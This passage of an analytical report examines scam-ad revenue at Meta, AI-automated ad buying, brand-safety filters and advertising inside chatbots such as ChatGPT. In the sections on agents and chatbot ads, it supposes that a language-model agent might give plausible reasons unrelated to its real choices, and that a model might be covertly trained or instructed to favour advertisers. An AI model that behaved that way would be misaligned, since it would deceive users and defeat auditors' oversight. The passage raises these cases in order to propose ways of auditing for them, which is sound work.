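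The argument applies even more strongly to generative AI. Long before AI could write posts, feeds had far more of them than anyone could read, so a shortage of falsehoods never limited their spread. AI-generated posts that nobody sees do no harm. AI adds to the harm only if it makes false posts more persuasive, helps them rank higher, or makes them so common that they crowd out everything else.

The United Nations says platforms' systems have "demonstrably favoured" controversial or sensational AI-generated content. Its only reference for that passage is a September 2023 essay on algorithmic amplification, which is too old to show how AI has changed feeds since then. More recent evidence tends to consist of counts of accounts rather than views. In July 2026 the New York Times found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers promoting supplements to Americans, according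 to MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). These accounts could produce a large or a tiny share of the health advice people see. Until someone measures that share, there isn't enough evidence for the strongest claims about AI in social feeds.

A weakness of the sceptical case is that it is about the average user, while serious harm may need only a few people. The United Nations cites a UK parliamentary inquiry which found that disinformation amplified by recommendation systems helped to trigger the riots after the Southport attack. A tiny fraction of a town's population can start a riot. Studies of feeds can also leave out ads, where false claims are far from rare. Milli and colleagues, for example, collected no promoted tweets.

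### Meta's income from scam ads

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces it. Late in 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. It also estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, every day. That is equivalent to five each for three billion people. These higher-risk ads alone earned Meta about $7 billion a year.

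Meta bans an advertiser only if its software estimates at least a 95 per cent chance that the advertiser is a fraudster. Below that level, Meta makes suspects pay more to win an ad auction. If the penalty were 50 per cent, for example, a suspect would have to bid $15 to beat an honest company's $10. This should drive out some fraudsters, but Meta earns more from each one that stays. Meta told Reuters that in tests the policy reduced scam reports and slightly reduced its total ad revenue.

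Personalisation makes the problem worse for the people most at risk. Someone who clicks on a scam ad is likely to see more of them, because the system treats the click as a sign of interest. The UN sees much the same fault in how platforms rank posts.

The documents are also better evidence that Meta put revenue before safety than any of the feed experiments. According to one document, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue, or about $135 million. Meta says this was a projection, not a hard limit. According to another, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest scam ads. It expected fines of up to $1 billion, so on those figures the ads would be profitable even if it was fined.

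In December 2025 Reuters reported that about 19 per cent of Meta's 2024 advertising revenue from China, more than $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024. Meta disbanded the team after input from Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, and the share rose to about 16 per cent by the middle of 2025. Meta says the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

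Meta has also disputed the main estimate of 10.1 per cent, calling it "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads. The company said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months. In early 2026 a Meta security manager, Rima Amin, told a London advertising conference that "real scams" might have made up 3 to 4 per cent of revenue in 2024. The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) put that share at $5 billion to $7 billion.

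The top of that range matches the $7 billion figure for higher-risk scam ads in Meta's own documents, so much of the dispute may be about what to count. The lower figure covers ads that Meta accepts were scams, while the higher one adds gambling, banned products and ads that only looked suspicious.

The choice of percentage affects other estimates. Ponsford (2025), in *Scam ads on Meta in UK*, calculated that Meta made at least £600 million from fraudulent ads in Britain in 2024, more than the whole news industry there made from online advertising. That estimate is 10 per cent of Meta's roughly £6 billion in British sales. At 3 to 4 per cent, the sum would be £180 million to £240 million, which might not exceed the news industry's online advertising revenue.

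Scam ads may also harm honest advertisers. Campaign Asia's *Adland faces calls to tackle scam ads* cites research by the industry think tank Credos, which found that scam ads have become the fastest-growing cause of distrust in British advertising. This partly supports the UN's argument that an unreliable environment hurts advertisers, although distrust in a survey doesn't necessarily mean lost sales.

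By the end of 2025, the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands had sued Meta over scam ads, two US senators had called for federal investigations, and the European Commission had formally asked the company how it manages the risk. Meta rejects the lawsuit's allegations.

### Errors in the brief's figures

The United Nations brief says Meta has acknowledged the 3 to 4 per cent, but it wrongly attributes to "independent research" the estimate that the share could be as high as 10 per cent. The 10 per cent is Meta's own projection, from documents that Reuters obtained. The mistake makes it look as if outside researchers checked Meta's figure and found it too low, when both figures come from inside the company. The brief itself cites the Reuters article elsewhere.

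The same passage says that Meta had verified 55 per cent of advertisers in 2024 and expected to reach 70 per cent in 2025. The Media Leader, the brief's source, gives these figures as shares of ad revenue. A few big companies can account for a large part of that revenue, so Meta could have verified the advertisers behind 70 per cent of it without verifying most of its advertisers. The passage also cites note 50, but the article is in endnote 49.

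The brief's 2025 revenue figure for Meta, $162.6 billion with 98.6 per cent from advertising, is also doubtful. Reuters put Meta's revenue at $164.5 billion in 2024 and $90 billion in the first half of 2025, so the 2025 total should be higher than the brief states.

### Checking who the advertisers are

Advertiser verification means a platform checks advertisers' identities before running their ads. Without it, a fraudster whom Meta bans can open another account with a new name and email address. Google began introducing verification for all advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had checked more than 90 per cent of them.

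According to the documents, Meta could verify every advertiser in a country within six weeks. It estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion. It would also lose up to 4.8 per cent of its total revenue by turning some advertisers away, which would be $7.9 billion based on 2024 revenue. Reuters reported on 31 December 2025 that Meta had decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Amin has since said that Meta hopes to get 90 per cent of its ad revenue from verified advertisers in 2026.

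In 2024 Taiwan ordered the big platforms to verify all advertisers. Meta's staff expected a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad and calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. In the company's own tests, verification in Taiwan and Singapore quickly cut scam ads by as much as 29 per cent. Taiwan's government claims that investment scam ads fell by 96 per cent over a year, but it had also started scanning ads with its own AI system and taking reports from the public.

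Some of the harm moved to other countries. When Meta could not show an unverified ad in Taiwan, its system showed the ad more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen, and Meta recovered much of the lost revenue. One country's law can therefore make the problem worse elsewhere.

Verification also fails if fraudsters can use someone else's account. Jeff Horwitz of Reuters rented access to accounts belonging to Chinese ad agencies, for $30 or less each, and ran ads promising returns of 10 per cent a week. The ads reached more than 20,000 people. Meta's internal figures for Taiwan also suggest that verification has limits, since verified advertisers still produced half as much rule-breaking advertising as unverified ones.

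### Ad libraries

An ad library is a public database of the ads on a platform. Meta opened one in 2018, after Russian advertisers posed as American activists during the 2016 election, and Google followed. Anyone can easily look for scams in Meta's library by searching for phrases such as "guaranteed profit".

The United Nations calls these ad libraries inadequate for rigorous research, and Reuters found evidence that supports this. In 2024 Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify all advertisers. Its staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads in Meta's library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Eventually they went four days without finding any. Japan did not introduce the requirement, and Meta added the method to its plans for other countries.

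Meta says this is not misleading, because deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform. That is true of each deleted ad, but if staff remove scams from the results for the 100 most popular searches, a regulator who uses those searches will see almost no scams, however many remain under other search terms. The regulator would do better with a random sample of all the ads people saw.

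Even an accurate ad library could not provide the object-level transparency that the UN wants. Ad libraries show who is advertising and what the ads look like, but an advertiser would also need to know which posts appeared beside its ads.

### Labels on AI-made ads

When the UN published its brief in April 2026, few countries had regulated AI in advertising specifically, but several had introduced laws requiring labels on AI-generated content, including ads. The brief recommends labels that also identify the AI model and the person or company responsible.

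Such a label would show that the doctor in an ad does not exist, but the doctor's advice could still be false. An official at the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog, told MediaPost that a virtual person cannot have used a product or felt its benefits. An AI-generated customer's testimonial that a supplement worked is therefore false, even with a label.

Labelling laws also depend on advertisers obeying them. A fraudster who lies about a weekly return of 10 per cent is unlikely to admit that the investor in the picture is fake, and people who get used to labels may trust an unlabelled fake more. Platforms could close part of this gap by labelling the ads they generate themselves, which would not depend on the advertiser's honesty. When Horwitz placed his test ads, Meta's software offered ten AI-generated versions, some with invented people and one promising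 "a steady weekly income with our proven system".

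## AI systems that buy ad space and screen content

Google and Meta increasingly sell advertisers a result, such as a sale or an app download, and use software to choose where the ads run. Advertisers rely on more software to keep those ads away from unsuitable pages and videos. These systems affect which publishers earn money, and advertisers rarely get a full account of the systems' choices.

### What Google and Meta automate

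With Performance Max, an advertiser can buy ads on Google Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and outside websites in a single campaign. Google's *About Performance Max campaigns* lists what the advertiser provides and what Google's AI does with it. Meta's equivalent is Advantage+. *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales and App* (Mahon, 2025), written for developers, says a campaign counts as Advantage+ when software manages its budget, audience and placements.

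| | Google Performance Max | Meta Advantage+ |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser supplies | Budget, goal, target cost or return, text, images and videos; optionally customer data and a product list | Budget, goal, ads and any knowledge of its customers |
| The software decides | Bids, audience, mix of channels and which ad to show; it can also write headlines, make videos and change the landing page | How to divide the budget, who sees the ads and where on Meta's services they run |
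| The advertiser gets back | Cost and sales for each channel; number of views for each website, app or video | Results for each type of placement, such as Instagram Reels |
| The advertiser can block | Types of content, named sites and search terms | Unsuitable content, through a filter with three levels |

Advertisers cannot set accuracy as a goal for the software that buys their ads. If a page of invented health advice attracts people who buy running shoes, software set to maximise shoe sales may buy ads there unless the advertiser has blocked the page.

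Google recommends Performance Max to companies that want results "without restricting where your ads appear". These companies can't directly decide how much of their budget each channel receives, according to Google's *About the channel performance report for Performance Max*, but they can influence the split by supplying different ads or blocking sites.

Google's Performance Max reports now show advertisers the cost and sales of each channel for any date after 6 June 2025. In September 2026 Google also began to split this data by channel for outside reporting tools, which had previously received a single "Cross-network" figure, as Supermetrics' *Google Ads reporting changes* describes.

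Google provides much less information about individual sites. According to its *Find or create placement reports for your Performance Max campaigns*, the report lists the websites, apps and videos where an ad appeared and how many times it appeared on each, but not the cost. The report leaves out Search, combines many of Google's own services into one line and hides the names of publishers that prefer to stay anonymous.

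Suppose a shoe company's channel report shows $12,000 spent on outside websites for 3 million views, an average of $4 per thousand. If the placement report shows 5,000 views on a content farm, the company can estimate that it spent about $20 there, including Google's share. But prices vary between sites, so the real figure could easily be $5 or $50. As Search Engine Journal points out, the advertiser also can't calculate the return on any single placement.

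The watchdog Check My Ads has complained that Performance Max prevents advertisers from working out which placements or audiences produce value, according to PPC Land's *Check My Ads challenges regulators on DMA GDPR enforcement for advertising*. The channel reports fix part of this problem, but the complaint is still valid for individual websites.

Castleman and Korolova (2024) attribute Meta's move away from detailed targeting partly to excitement about AI, and partly to privacy policies and civil rights settlements that changed what advertisers could target. Taking choices away from advertisers can therefore prevent some discrimination, but it also leaves them less able to explain who saw their ads. Campaign Asia's *Meta aims to fully automate ad creation with AI by 2026* describes a plan to go further, under which an advertiser would need to supply only a budget and a product image or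 web address.

### Agents that buy from many sellers

In agentic buying, an AI system can deal with many sellers on the advertiser's behalf. *Explaining agentic AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes software that receives a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out without a person approving each one. For the shoe company, the goal might be to reach runners under 40 in May for no more than $8 per thousand views. The agent would ask sellers what space they had, check their audiences, negotiate prices and book the ads. It could then move money towards the sellers whose space produced the best results.

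In Performance Max, Google decides how to spend an advertiser's money and also sells much of the ad space. An independent agent could avoid this conflict of interest, but its owner may have other conflicts, for instance if the owner is a media agency that earns more from some sellers than from others.

Agents need a common format for offers and orders, and the industry has two competing ones. Cross-Kovoor (2025), in *Industry Coalition Ushers in Age of Agent-to-Agent Trading with Ad Context Protocol*, reported the launch of the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) on 15 October 2025. It lets agents find ad space, buy it and manage campaigns on different platforms. The founders include Yahoo, PubMatic and Scope3, and each committed $10,000 a year, according to AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol Aims To Make Sense Of Agentic Ad Demand*. Some observers asked why the industry needed another protocol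 when it made so little use of its existing ones.

The other format, AAMP, comes from the IAB Tech Lab, which maintains the technical standard for most open ad auctions. The two formats overlap on 13 functions, according to the Tech Lab's chief operating officer (Rijo, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*, August 2026). The Tech Lab has kept developing AAMP. It released version 2.3 in July to help companies move from tests to live buying, and in September it proposed a standard way for agents to request and submit offers. According to MediaPost's *Tech Lab Proposes RFP-To-Buy Process For Agentic Ads, Seeks Comment* (2026), consultation on the proposal would close on 22 October.

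Companies are using these agents cautiously. In July, MediaPost's *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026) reported some adoption but said the argument over standards was slowing it. In August, Rijo reported that agents still generally stopped before money moved. In October, IBC's *Call my agent* described more experiments and efficiency projects than fully autonomous buying.

Large companies are nevertheless preparing for agents to do more. Amazon opened its advertising system to outside AI agents in a public test in February 2026 (Despins, 2026). By June, WPP Media was testing a buyer agent with Comcast, Disney, Fox, NBCU, Netflix and Paramount, according to MediaPost's *WPP Media Unveils Prototype For New 'Buyer Agent' Standard* (2026). These are well-known sellers, so the tests will provide little evidence about whether an agent can avoid content farms.

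There is not yet much evidence that AI agents save advertisers money or make expensive mistakes. A useful trial would give an agent and a human team equal budgets, then compare the ad prices each paid, the sales each produced and the share of each budget that went to junk sites. Demonstrations by the companies that sell agents are a poor substitute for such a trial.

### How opacity can build up

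The United Nations warns that "opacity compounds when multiple autonomous systems interact", until it becomes almost impossible to trace how disinformation or scams spread. To illustrate, suppose a purchase passes through four systems (the buyer's agent, a demand-side platform, an exchange and the seller's agent), and each keeps a usable record of 90 per cent of its decisions. If the gaps fall at random, an investigator can follow only 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, of purchases from beginning to end. With eight systems, the share falls to 43 per cent.

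Even complete records may not explain an outcome. For example, a buyer's agent might spend more on a site because ads there get clicks, and the site's software might respond by publishing more stories of the same kind. Both systems would have followed their instructions, but no single log would show why the site had grown.

The brief somewhat exaggerates the change when it says agentic buying removes human judgement from decisions about which content gets distributed, because people didn't judge individual pages in ordinary programmatic auctions either. Most of the problem already exists in Performance Max and Advantage+, which manage advertisers' budgets today, while agents that trade with each other are still mostly experimental.

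AI agents could make ad buying easier to trace than deals people make over the phone, which may leave no log of each step. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Ad Tech Leaders Launch Open ‘Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)’* describes early demonstrations in which agents logged every step and could wait for a person's approval.

This is a good argument for agents only if advertisers can get the logs and learn from them why the agent made its decisions. An agent built on a language model can write a plausible reason for choosing a seller even if that reason had little to do with the choice. An auditor would learn more by running the decision again with one fact changed, such as the seller's name or price. To do that, the auditor would need the original instructions, the offers the agent saw and the exact version of the model.

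### What a record of one purchase would contain

The UN brief proposes object-level transparency, with a "full decision trace for each transaction", but doesn't set out a format for the record. Much of the necessary information appears in the Media Rating Council's *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards* (2026), a voluntary standard from the US body that audits advertising measurement. The table combines the UN proposal and the MRC standard in an invented example.

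| Part of the record | Example | Does the auction standard cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction ID | A unique code for this ad view | Required in open auctions, with a condition |
| Placement ID | Second ad slot on a running website's injury page | Required in open auctions, with the same condition |
| Supply chain | Publisher, one reseller, exchange | Required in open auctions |
| Price | Bid $6 per thousand, minimum $3, paid $4.40 | Required, but the seller may report samples or totals |
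| Factors in the auction | The ad's relevance score and its effect on the bid | Required on closed platforms, but not the exact algorithm |
| Content | A saved copy of the page, post or AI output | No |
| Safety check | Filter version, risk score and the advertiser's limit | Encourages outside measurement |
| Buying decision | The advertiser's instructions, offers compared, model version and who approved the purchase | No |

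Sellers have to provide the two IDs only if the buyer's software will submit several bids for a slot when it can. In return, the seller gets more offers to choose from.

The standard also covers auctions that use AI. A seller should list the factors that most affected where an ad ran and what it cost, and should document the model's training data and known limitations. The Media Rating Council plans separate work on AI in buying tools, and that work might eventually cover an agent's decisions.

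#### What the data would cost

The United Nations says the technology for such records already exists, because financial systems track tiny transactions precisely. *A New Future for Digital Advertising*, by Check My Ads, similarly calls for rules modelled on finance and consumer protection. The Media Rating Council is more cautious and lets sellers report samples because of the cost of data and computing.

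Storage looks inexpensive for a single advertiser. At the ANA's average price of $4.42 per thousand views, the shoe company's $100,000 would buy about 22.6 million views. At 2 kilobytes each, the records of those views would fill 45 gigabytes. Adding a 500-kilobyte picture of every page would bring the total to about 11 terabytes. At 2 cents per gigabyte a month, storing it all would cost roughly $230 a month.

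The whole market is much larger, with hundreds of billions of ad views sold every day. Saving a picture of each of 200 billion views would take 100 million gigabytes of new storage daily. Sellers could avoid most of this storage by saving one copy of an unchanged page and linking thousands of records to it. This would not work for feeds and AI outputs, which differ from person to person.

#### The conflict with privacy

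An advertiser needs to know what was on the page but usually not who was reading it. If each record includes the exact time and a device ID, though, a series of them can reveal that someone spent an evening reading about cancer or debt. A snapshot of an AI output can reveal just as much if it repeats the person's question.

Ad auctions can already send a person's data to thousands of bidders even though only one wins, Check My Ads argues in comments summarised in PPC Land's *Check My Ads challenges auction transparency standards*. A new archive might give data brokers another source of such data.

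A seller could limit the personal data in its records, as the UN asks, by removing device IDs, rounding the time to the nearest hour and deleting the user's question. But investigators need device data to detect bots, so these changes would make the records less useful against fraud. As a compromise, the seller could give advertisers the records without personal data and let an independent auditor inspect the rest under strict limits.

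Tools for this partly exist. IAB Tech Lab's *Accountability Platform Version 1.0* (2024) sets out logs for both the company that sends data and the one that receives it, including a transaction ID and the person's privacy choices. An auditor could compare the two logs to see whether those choices were passed on unchanged.

#### Who objects

Advertising-technology companies are often reluctant to show where advertisers' money goes, according to AdExchanger's *Ad Tech Companies Are Getting Graded On Log-File Transparency*. Some have an obvious reason, since detailed records could expose high fees or poor sites. Transparency can also weaken sellers' bargaining power. In August 2025 Prebid.org, which makes widely used auction software for publishers, stopped its transaction IDs from working across exchanges, so buyers could no longer use them to recognise the same ad slot on several exchanges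 and choose the cheapest offer.

Check My Ads, by contrast, thinks the auction standard is too weak. In October 2025 it complained that the draft mostly encouraged disclosure and was easier on closed platforms such as Google, Meta and Amazon. It also objected that members of the Media Rating Council could help write and vote on rules under which they might later seek accreditation.

The final version, published in January 2026, turned many of the recommendations into requirements and told closed platforms to provide comparable data fields. But those platforms can choose their own minimum set of data, and audits are still voluntary. The weakest rules therefore apply to most auction spending, since the Council says the vast majority of it goes through closed platforms.

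### How a filter classifies a page or video

A brand-safety tool usually makes its decision before the ad appears. For a web page, the process works roughly as follows.

1. The verification firm's software reads the page and stores the result under its web address.
2. A language-processing model scores the text for categories such as violence, hate speech or sexual material.
3. The advertiser, or its agency, chooses the highest acceptable score for each category and may add a list of banned words.
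4. When the page offers an ad slot, the demand-side platform looks up the scores and decides whether to bid.
5. After the sale, code attached to the ad may check the page again and stop the ad or record a problem.

To screen a video, the software can transcribe the speech and check the title, the description and a sample of frames. It may miss a short scene that falls between those frames. Live video is harder to screen because the content changes after the ad starts.

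Banned-word lists are the crudest part of the system because a ban on "shot" and "attack" can block a football report as easily as a report of a murder. According to PPC Land's account of the Check My Ads comments, advertisers paid for years for tools that checked only keywords, until the Media Rating Council issued a policy requiring analysis of the content itself. Better models can use the rest of the sentence, but the United Nations says AI tools still miss nuance, sarcasm and some high-risk AI-generated material.

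The advertiser's settings matter as much as the model. Meta lets advertisers choose expanded, moderate or limited levels of content. A cautious manager has good reason to choose limited, the strictest level, because the chief executive may complain if an ad appears beside a report of a massacre, but probably nobody will complain if the ad fails to reach newspaper readers.

### Why filters miss harmful pages and block good ones

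Suppose a filter checks 1,000,000 possible placements, of which 2 per cent are unsuitable. It catches 90 per cent of the unsuitable ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Acceptable | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

The filter is useful because it cuts the share of unsuitable placements from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But the advertiser still has 2,000 unsuitable placements, and 73 per cent of what the filter blocks is acceptable. This is because a small error rate on 980,000 acceptable pages produces more flags than a high success rate on 20,000 unsuitable ones.

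Changing the filter's settings to reduce one type of error increases the other. A looser filter might catch only 80 per cent of the unsuitable placements but wrongly flag just 1 per cent of the rest. It would block 9,800 acceptable placements instead of 49,000, but miss 4,000 unsuitable ones instead of 2,000.

The mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across publishers. Serious news contains many of the words and images that filters screen for, because reporters cover wars, crimes and racism. Suppose 50,000 of the acceptable placements are on serious news sites and the filter wrongly flags 30 per cent of them, or 15,000. The other 34,000 mistakes would then be spread over 930,000 placements, a rate of about 3.7 per cent, so news publishers would lose this advertiser's money about eight times as often as other publishers.

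A publisher can still sell a blocked slot to another company, usually for less. If it gets half the normal price for the 30 per cent of slots that the filter blocks, its total ad income falls by 15 per cent. A content farm that publishes recipes and travel tips may lose almost nothing, since its pages contain little that a filter would block.

This supports the UN's complaint that brand-safety practices take money from news, including coverage of climate change and content for marginalised groups. The size of the loss depends on the real error rates, which advertisers seldom know. Purchase records would not be enough to measure them, because an advertiser never buys a blocked slot, so the verification firm would also have to keep a sample of what it blocked.

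### Audits of the verification firms

Adalytics, which also found ads reaching bots, published the best-known test of these filters in August 2024. It found major brands' ads on user-written pages containing racial slurs and sexual material, even though the pages or ads carried code from DoubleVerify or Integral Ad Science, two of the largest verification firms. Adalytics sells analysis to advertisers, so it may benefit when its rivals look bad.

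DoubleVerify replied that the researcher had searched for racist terms to get those results. That is a reasonable objection to using the examples to estimate an error rate, but they can be real even if they are rare. In the calculation above, a verification firm could truthfully say that 99.8 per cent of the placements it allowed were suitable, and a determined investigator could still collect hundreds of screenshots of the rest.

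In February 2025, two US senators questioned Amazon and Google after Adalytics reported ads on websites that hosted child sexual abuse material. DoubleVerify rejected Adalytics's findings on bots, arguing that advertisers don't pay for the bot views it removes after an ad runs. It also sued Adalytics for defamation.

A random sample would show more about how often the screening makes mistakes than another set of screenshots would. At the error rates in the example, people who checked 10,000 allowed placements would find about 21 unsuitable ones on average, and usually between 12 and 30. Checking 1,000 blocked placements would be enough to show that roughly 730 were acceptable. Neither check would be expensive for a large advertiser, but both would require the verification firm's data.

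### Do ads beside hard news harm brands?

Keeping ads away from serious news makes commercial sense only if they perform worse there. The UN brief cites research by Stagwell, an advertising group that runs a campaign to bring advertisers back to news. In 2024 Stagwell's polling company, HarrisX, showed ads beside different kinds of article to nearly 50,000 American adults. People were about as willing to buy from companies whose ads appeared beside stories on crime, inflation or the Middle East as from companies whose ads appeared beside sport or entertainment stories.

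The experiment had a large sample, so it is unlikely to have missed a big average effect. But it measured what people said they would buy, not what they bought. An average can also hide unusual cases, such as an airline's ad next to a report of a plane crash. That risk could justify keeping ads away from certain stories, but it hardly justifies keeping them away from all news.

The brief also cites a NewsGuard article arguing that news improves ad performance, but NewsGuard's ratings business gives it an interest in the answer too. Integral Ad Science, which sells brand-safety tools, has an interest in the opposite answer. In 2019 it reported that people liked the same ads more in high-quality surroundings than in low-quality ones. This doesn't contradict Stagwell's finding, because low-quality surroundings are not the same as upsetting news from a trusted newspaper.

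Ahmad and colleagues' gift-card experiment supports the same conclusion, since some customers abandoned companies that had advertised on misinformation sites. The evidence gives advertisers some reason to avoid false content but little reason to avoid accurate reports of terrible events. A filter that scores pages mainly for violence or controversy can easily fail to separate the two.

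## Advertising inside chatbots and AI search

A brand-safety filter can score a web page before the ad auction because the page already exists, but a chatbot writes its answer only after someone asks a question, and it may answer the next person differently. Lists of excluded websites are of little use in chatbots, so advertisers largely depend on the AI company to keep their ads away from false or harmful answers.

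### Which AI products carry ads

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It first showed them to logged-in American adults on the Free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads, and Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and OpenAI was extending ads to a total of 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

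Google started earlier, bringing ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, as Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) note in *Just Ask for a Table*. In January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to begin putting ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

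The entries for Copilot and Claude below come from a survey of official statements in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

| Product | The company's position | Where ads appear |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ads since February 2026 | Below the answer, with a label |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads on desktop since May 2025 | In AI search results |
| Gemini app | No current plans for ads (January 2026) | – |
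| Microsoft Copilot | Sells ads (May 2026) | Separate from the answer |
| Meta AI | Conversations help Meta choose ads since December 2025 | On Facebook and Instagram |
| Grok | Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that they would be able to pay to appear in its suggestions | In the answer, under that plan |
| Claude | No ads (May 2026) | – |

Anthropic, which makes Claude, rules out sponsored links beside a conversation and paid influence on answers. It argued in February 2026 that people bring personal problems and difficult work to a chatbot, and that ad income would give the company a reason to keep them talking or steer them towards a purchase. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so refusing ads costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, which pays for a much larger free service.

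ChatGPT's ad revenue has grown quickly. It reached an annualised rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the rate at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holiday season (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). An annualised rate assumes that revenue will continue at a short recent period's pace for a year, so a figure taken after Cyber Monday probably overstates a full year's income. Even $3 billion would be 0.23 per cent of WPP Media's forecast for worldwide advertising in 2026, or about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

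### Beside, inside or behind the answer

An AI company can sell advertisers a space next to the answer, a place within it, or influence over what it says.

| Design | Example | What the user can detect | How a false or biased claim could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad beside the answer | A shoe ad below ChatGPT's advice on marathon training | The ad and who paid for it | In the ad itself, as with scam ads on Facebook |
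| Sponsored item within the answer | A labelled hotel in a list of recommended hotels | Which item is sponsored, but not whether payment changed its rank or description | In the choice of items, their order and the wording around them |
| Payment that alters the answer | A travel assistant with hidden instructions to favour certain airlines | Usually nothing, unless the company discloses it | Anywhere in the answer, including in what it leaves out |

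Chatbots make mistakes, so an honest ad can also appear beside a false answer. The advertiser then helps pay for a false claim it did not influence, much as it does when its ad appears on a content farm.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* argues that the ads companies sell today are visibly separate from the answers, while influence built into an answer can go undetected. An outside audit of ChatGPT, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, fits the first claim. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, who published it in August 2026, created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. The ads were clearly separate from the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

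The audit also found that accounts representing poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by 2% with each extra $1,000 of median household income. Over a difference of $50,000, the odds for the richer account were little more than a third of those for the poorer one (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The researchers could not explain the pattern and did not claim that OpenAI intended it. If it holds for real users, people with less money will be more exposed to any misleading ads that get through.

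### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, unless the user turns this off, to past chats and past responses to ads. Its system uses a language model to infer what the user wants from several messages, as Osmundson (2026) describes in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. The system turns the conversation into search queries, looks for matching ads and selects candidates for an auction.

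The outcome of the auction depends on relevance as well as price. In the textbook version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Suppose a shoe company bids $2 a click with a relevance of 0.9, and a bank bids $3 with a relevance of 0.4. The shoe company wins by 1.8 to 1.2 and pays 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or about $1.33.

An ad can be relevant without being true. For example, an ad for a worthless supplement for tired runners could be highly relevant to a question about tired legs. OpenAI says it keeps ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics, which should prevent many of the most harmful placements. But software has to classify the question about tired legs as health or sport, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how a language model can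 do this reliably across billions of personal questions.

OpenAI has also signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic, two programmatic advertising companies that connect advertisers with websites' ad space, to fill unused ad space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals with Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. Advertisers can set budgets, place bids and upload ads through these companies' software. This adds another intermediary between the advertiser and the answer beside its ad.

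### Can outsiders check that ads don't influence answers?

OpenAI listed "answer independence" among its advertising principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The company says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not try to maximise the time people spend with the chatbot.

According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system that selects ads for ChatGPT runs separately from the one that writes replies, so a fault in the ad service does not delay an answer. This separation makes a particular ad less likely to change a particular reply, but commercial interests could still influence how OpenAI trains the model.

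Outsiders could test part of the promise with the Free plan's opt-out. They could create pairs of matching accounts, turn ads off in one of each pair, ask both which running shoes to buy and count how often the answers recommend an advertiser's shoes. If ChatGPT normally recommends a certain shoe in 20 per cent of answers, researchers would need about 290 answers per group to reliably detect a rise to 30 per cent, and about 6,500 per group to detect a rise to 22 per cent. A university team could manage that, since the August audit included far more conversations. Comparing Free with a paid plan would be a worse test, because the plans may use different models.

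A model that OpenAI had trained to favour advertisers would probably pass this test, because the bias would affect both groups. The NYU Stern Center points out that users cannot detect such changes without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process (further training that shapes a model's behaviour). Researchers could also compare a brand's mentions before and after it started advertising, although a big campaign can increase mentions without any favouritism by making the brand more prominent online. There is no sign that OpenAI has broken its promise, but outsiders have confirmed only the part about where the ads appear.

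### Do people notice a sponsored answer?

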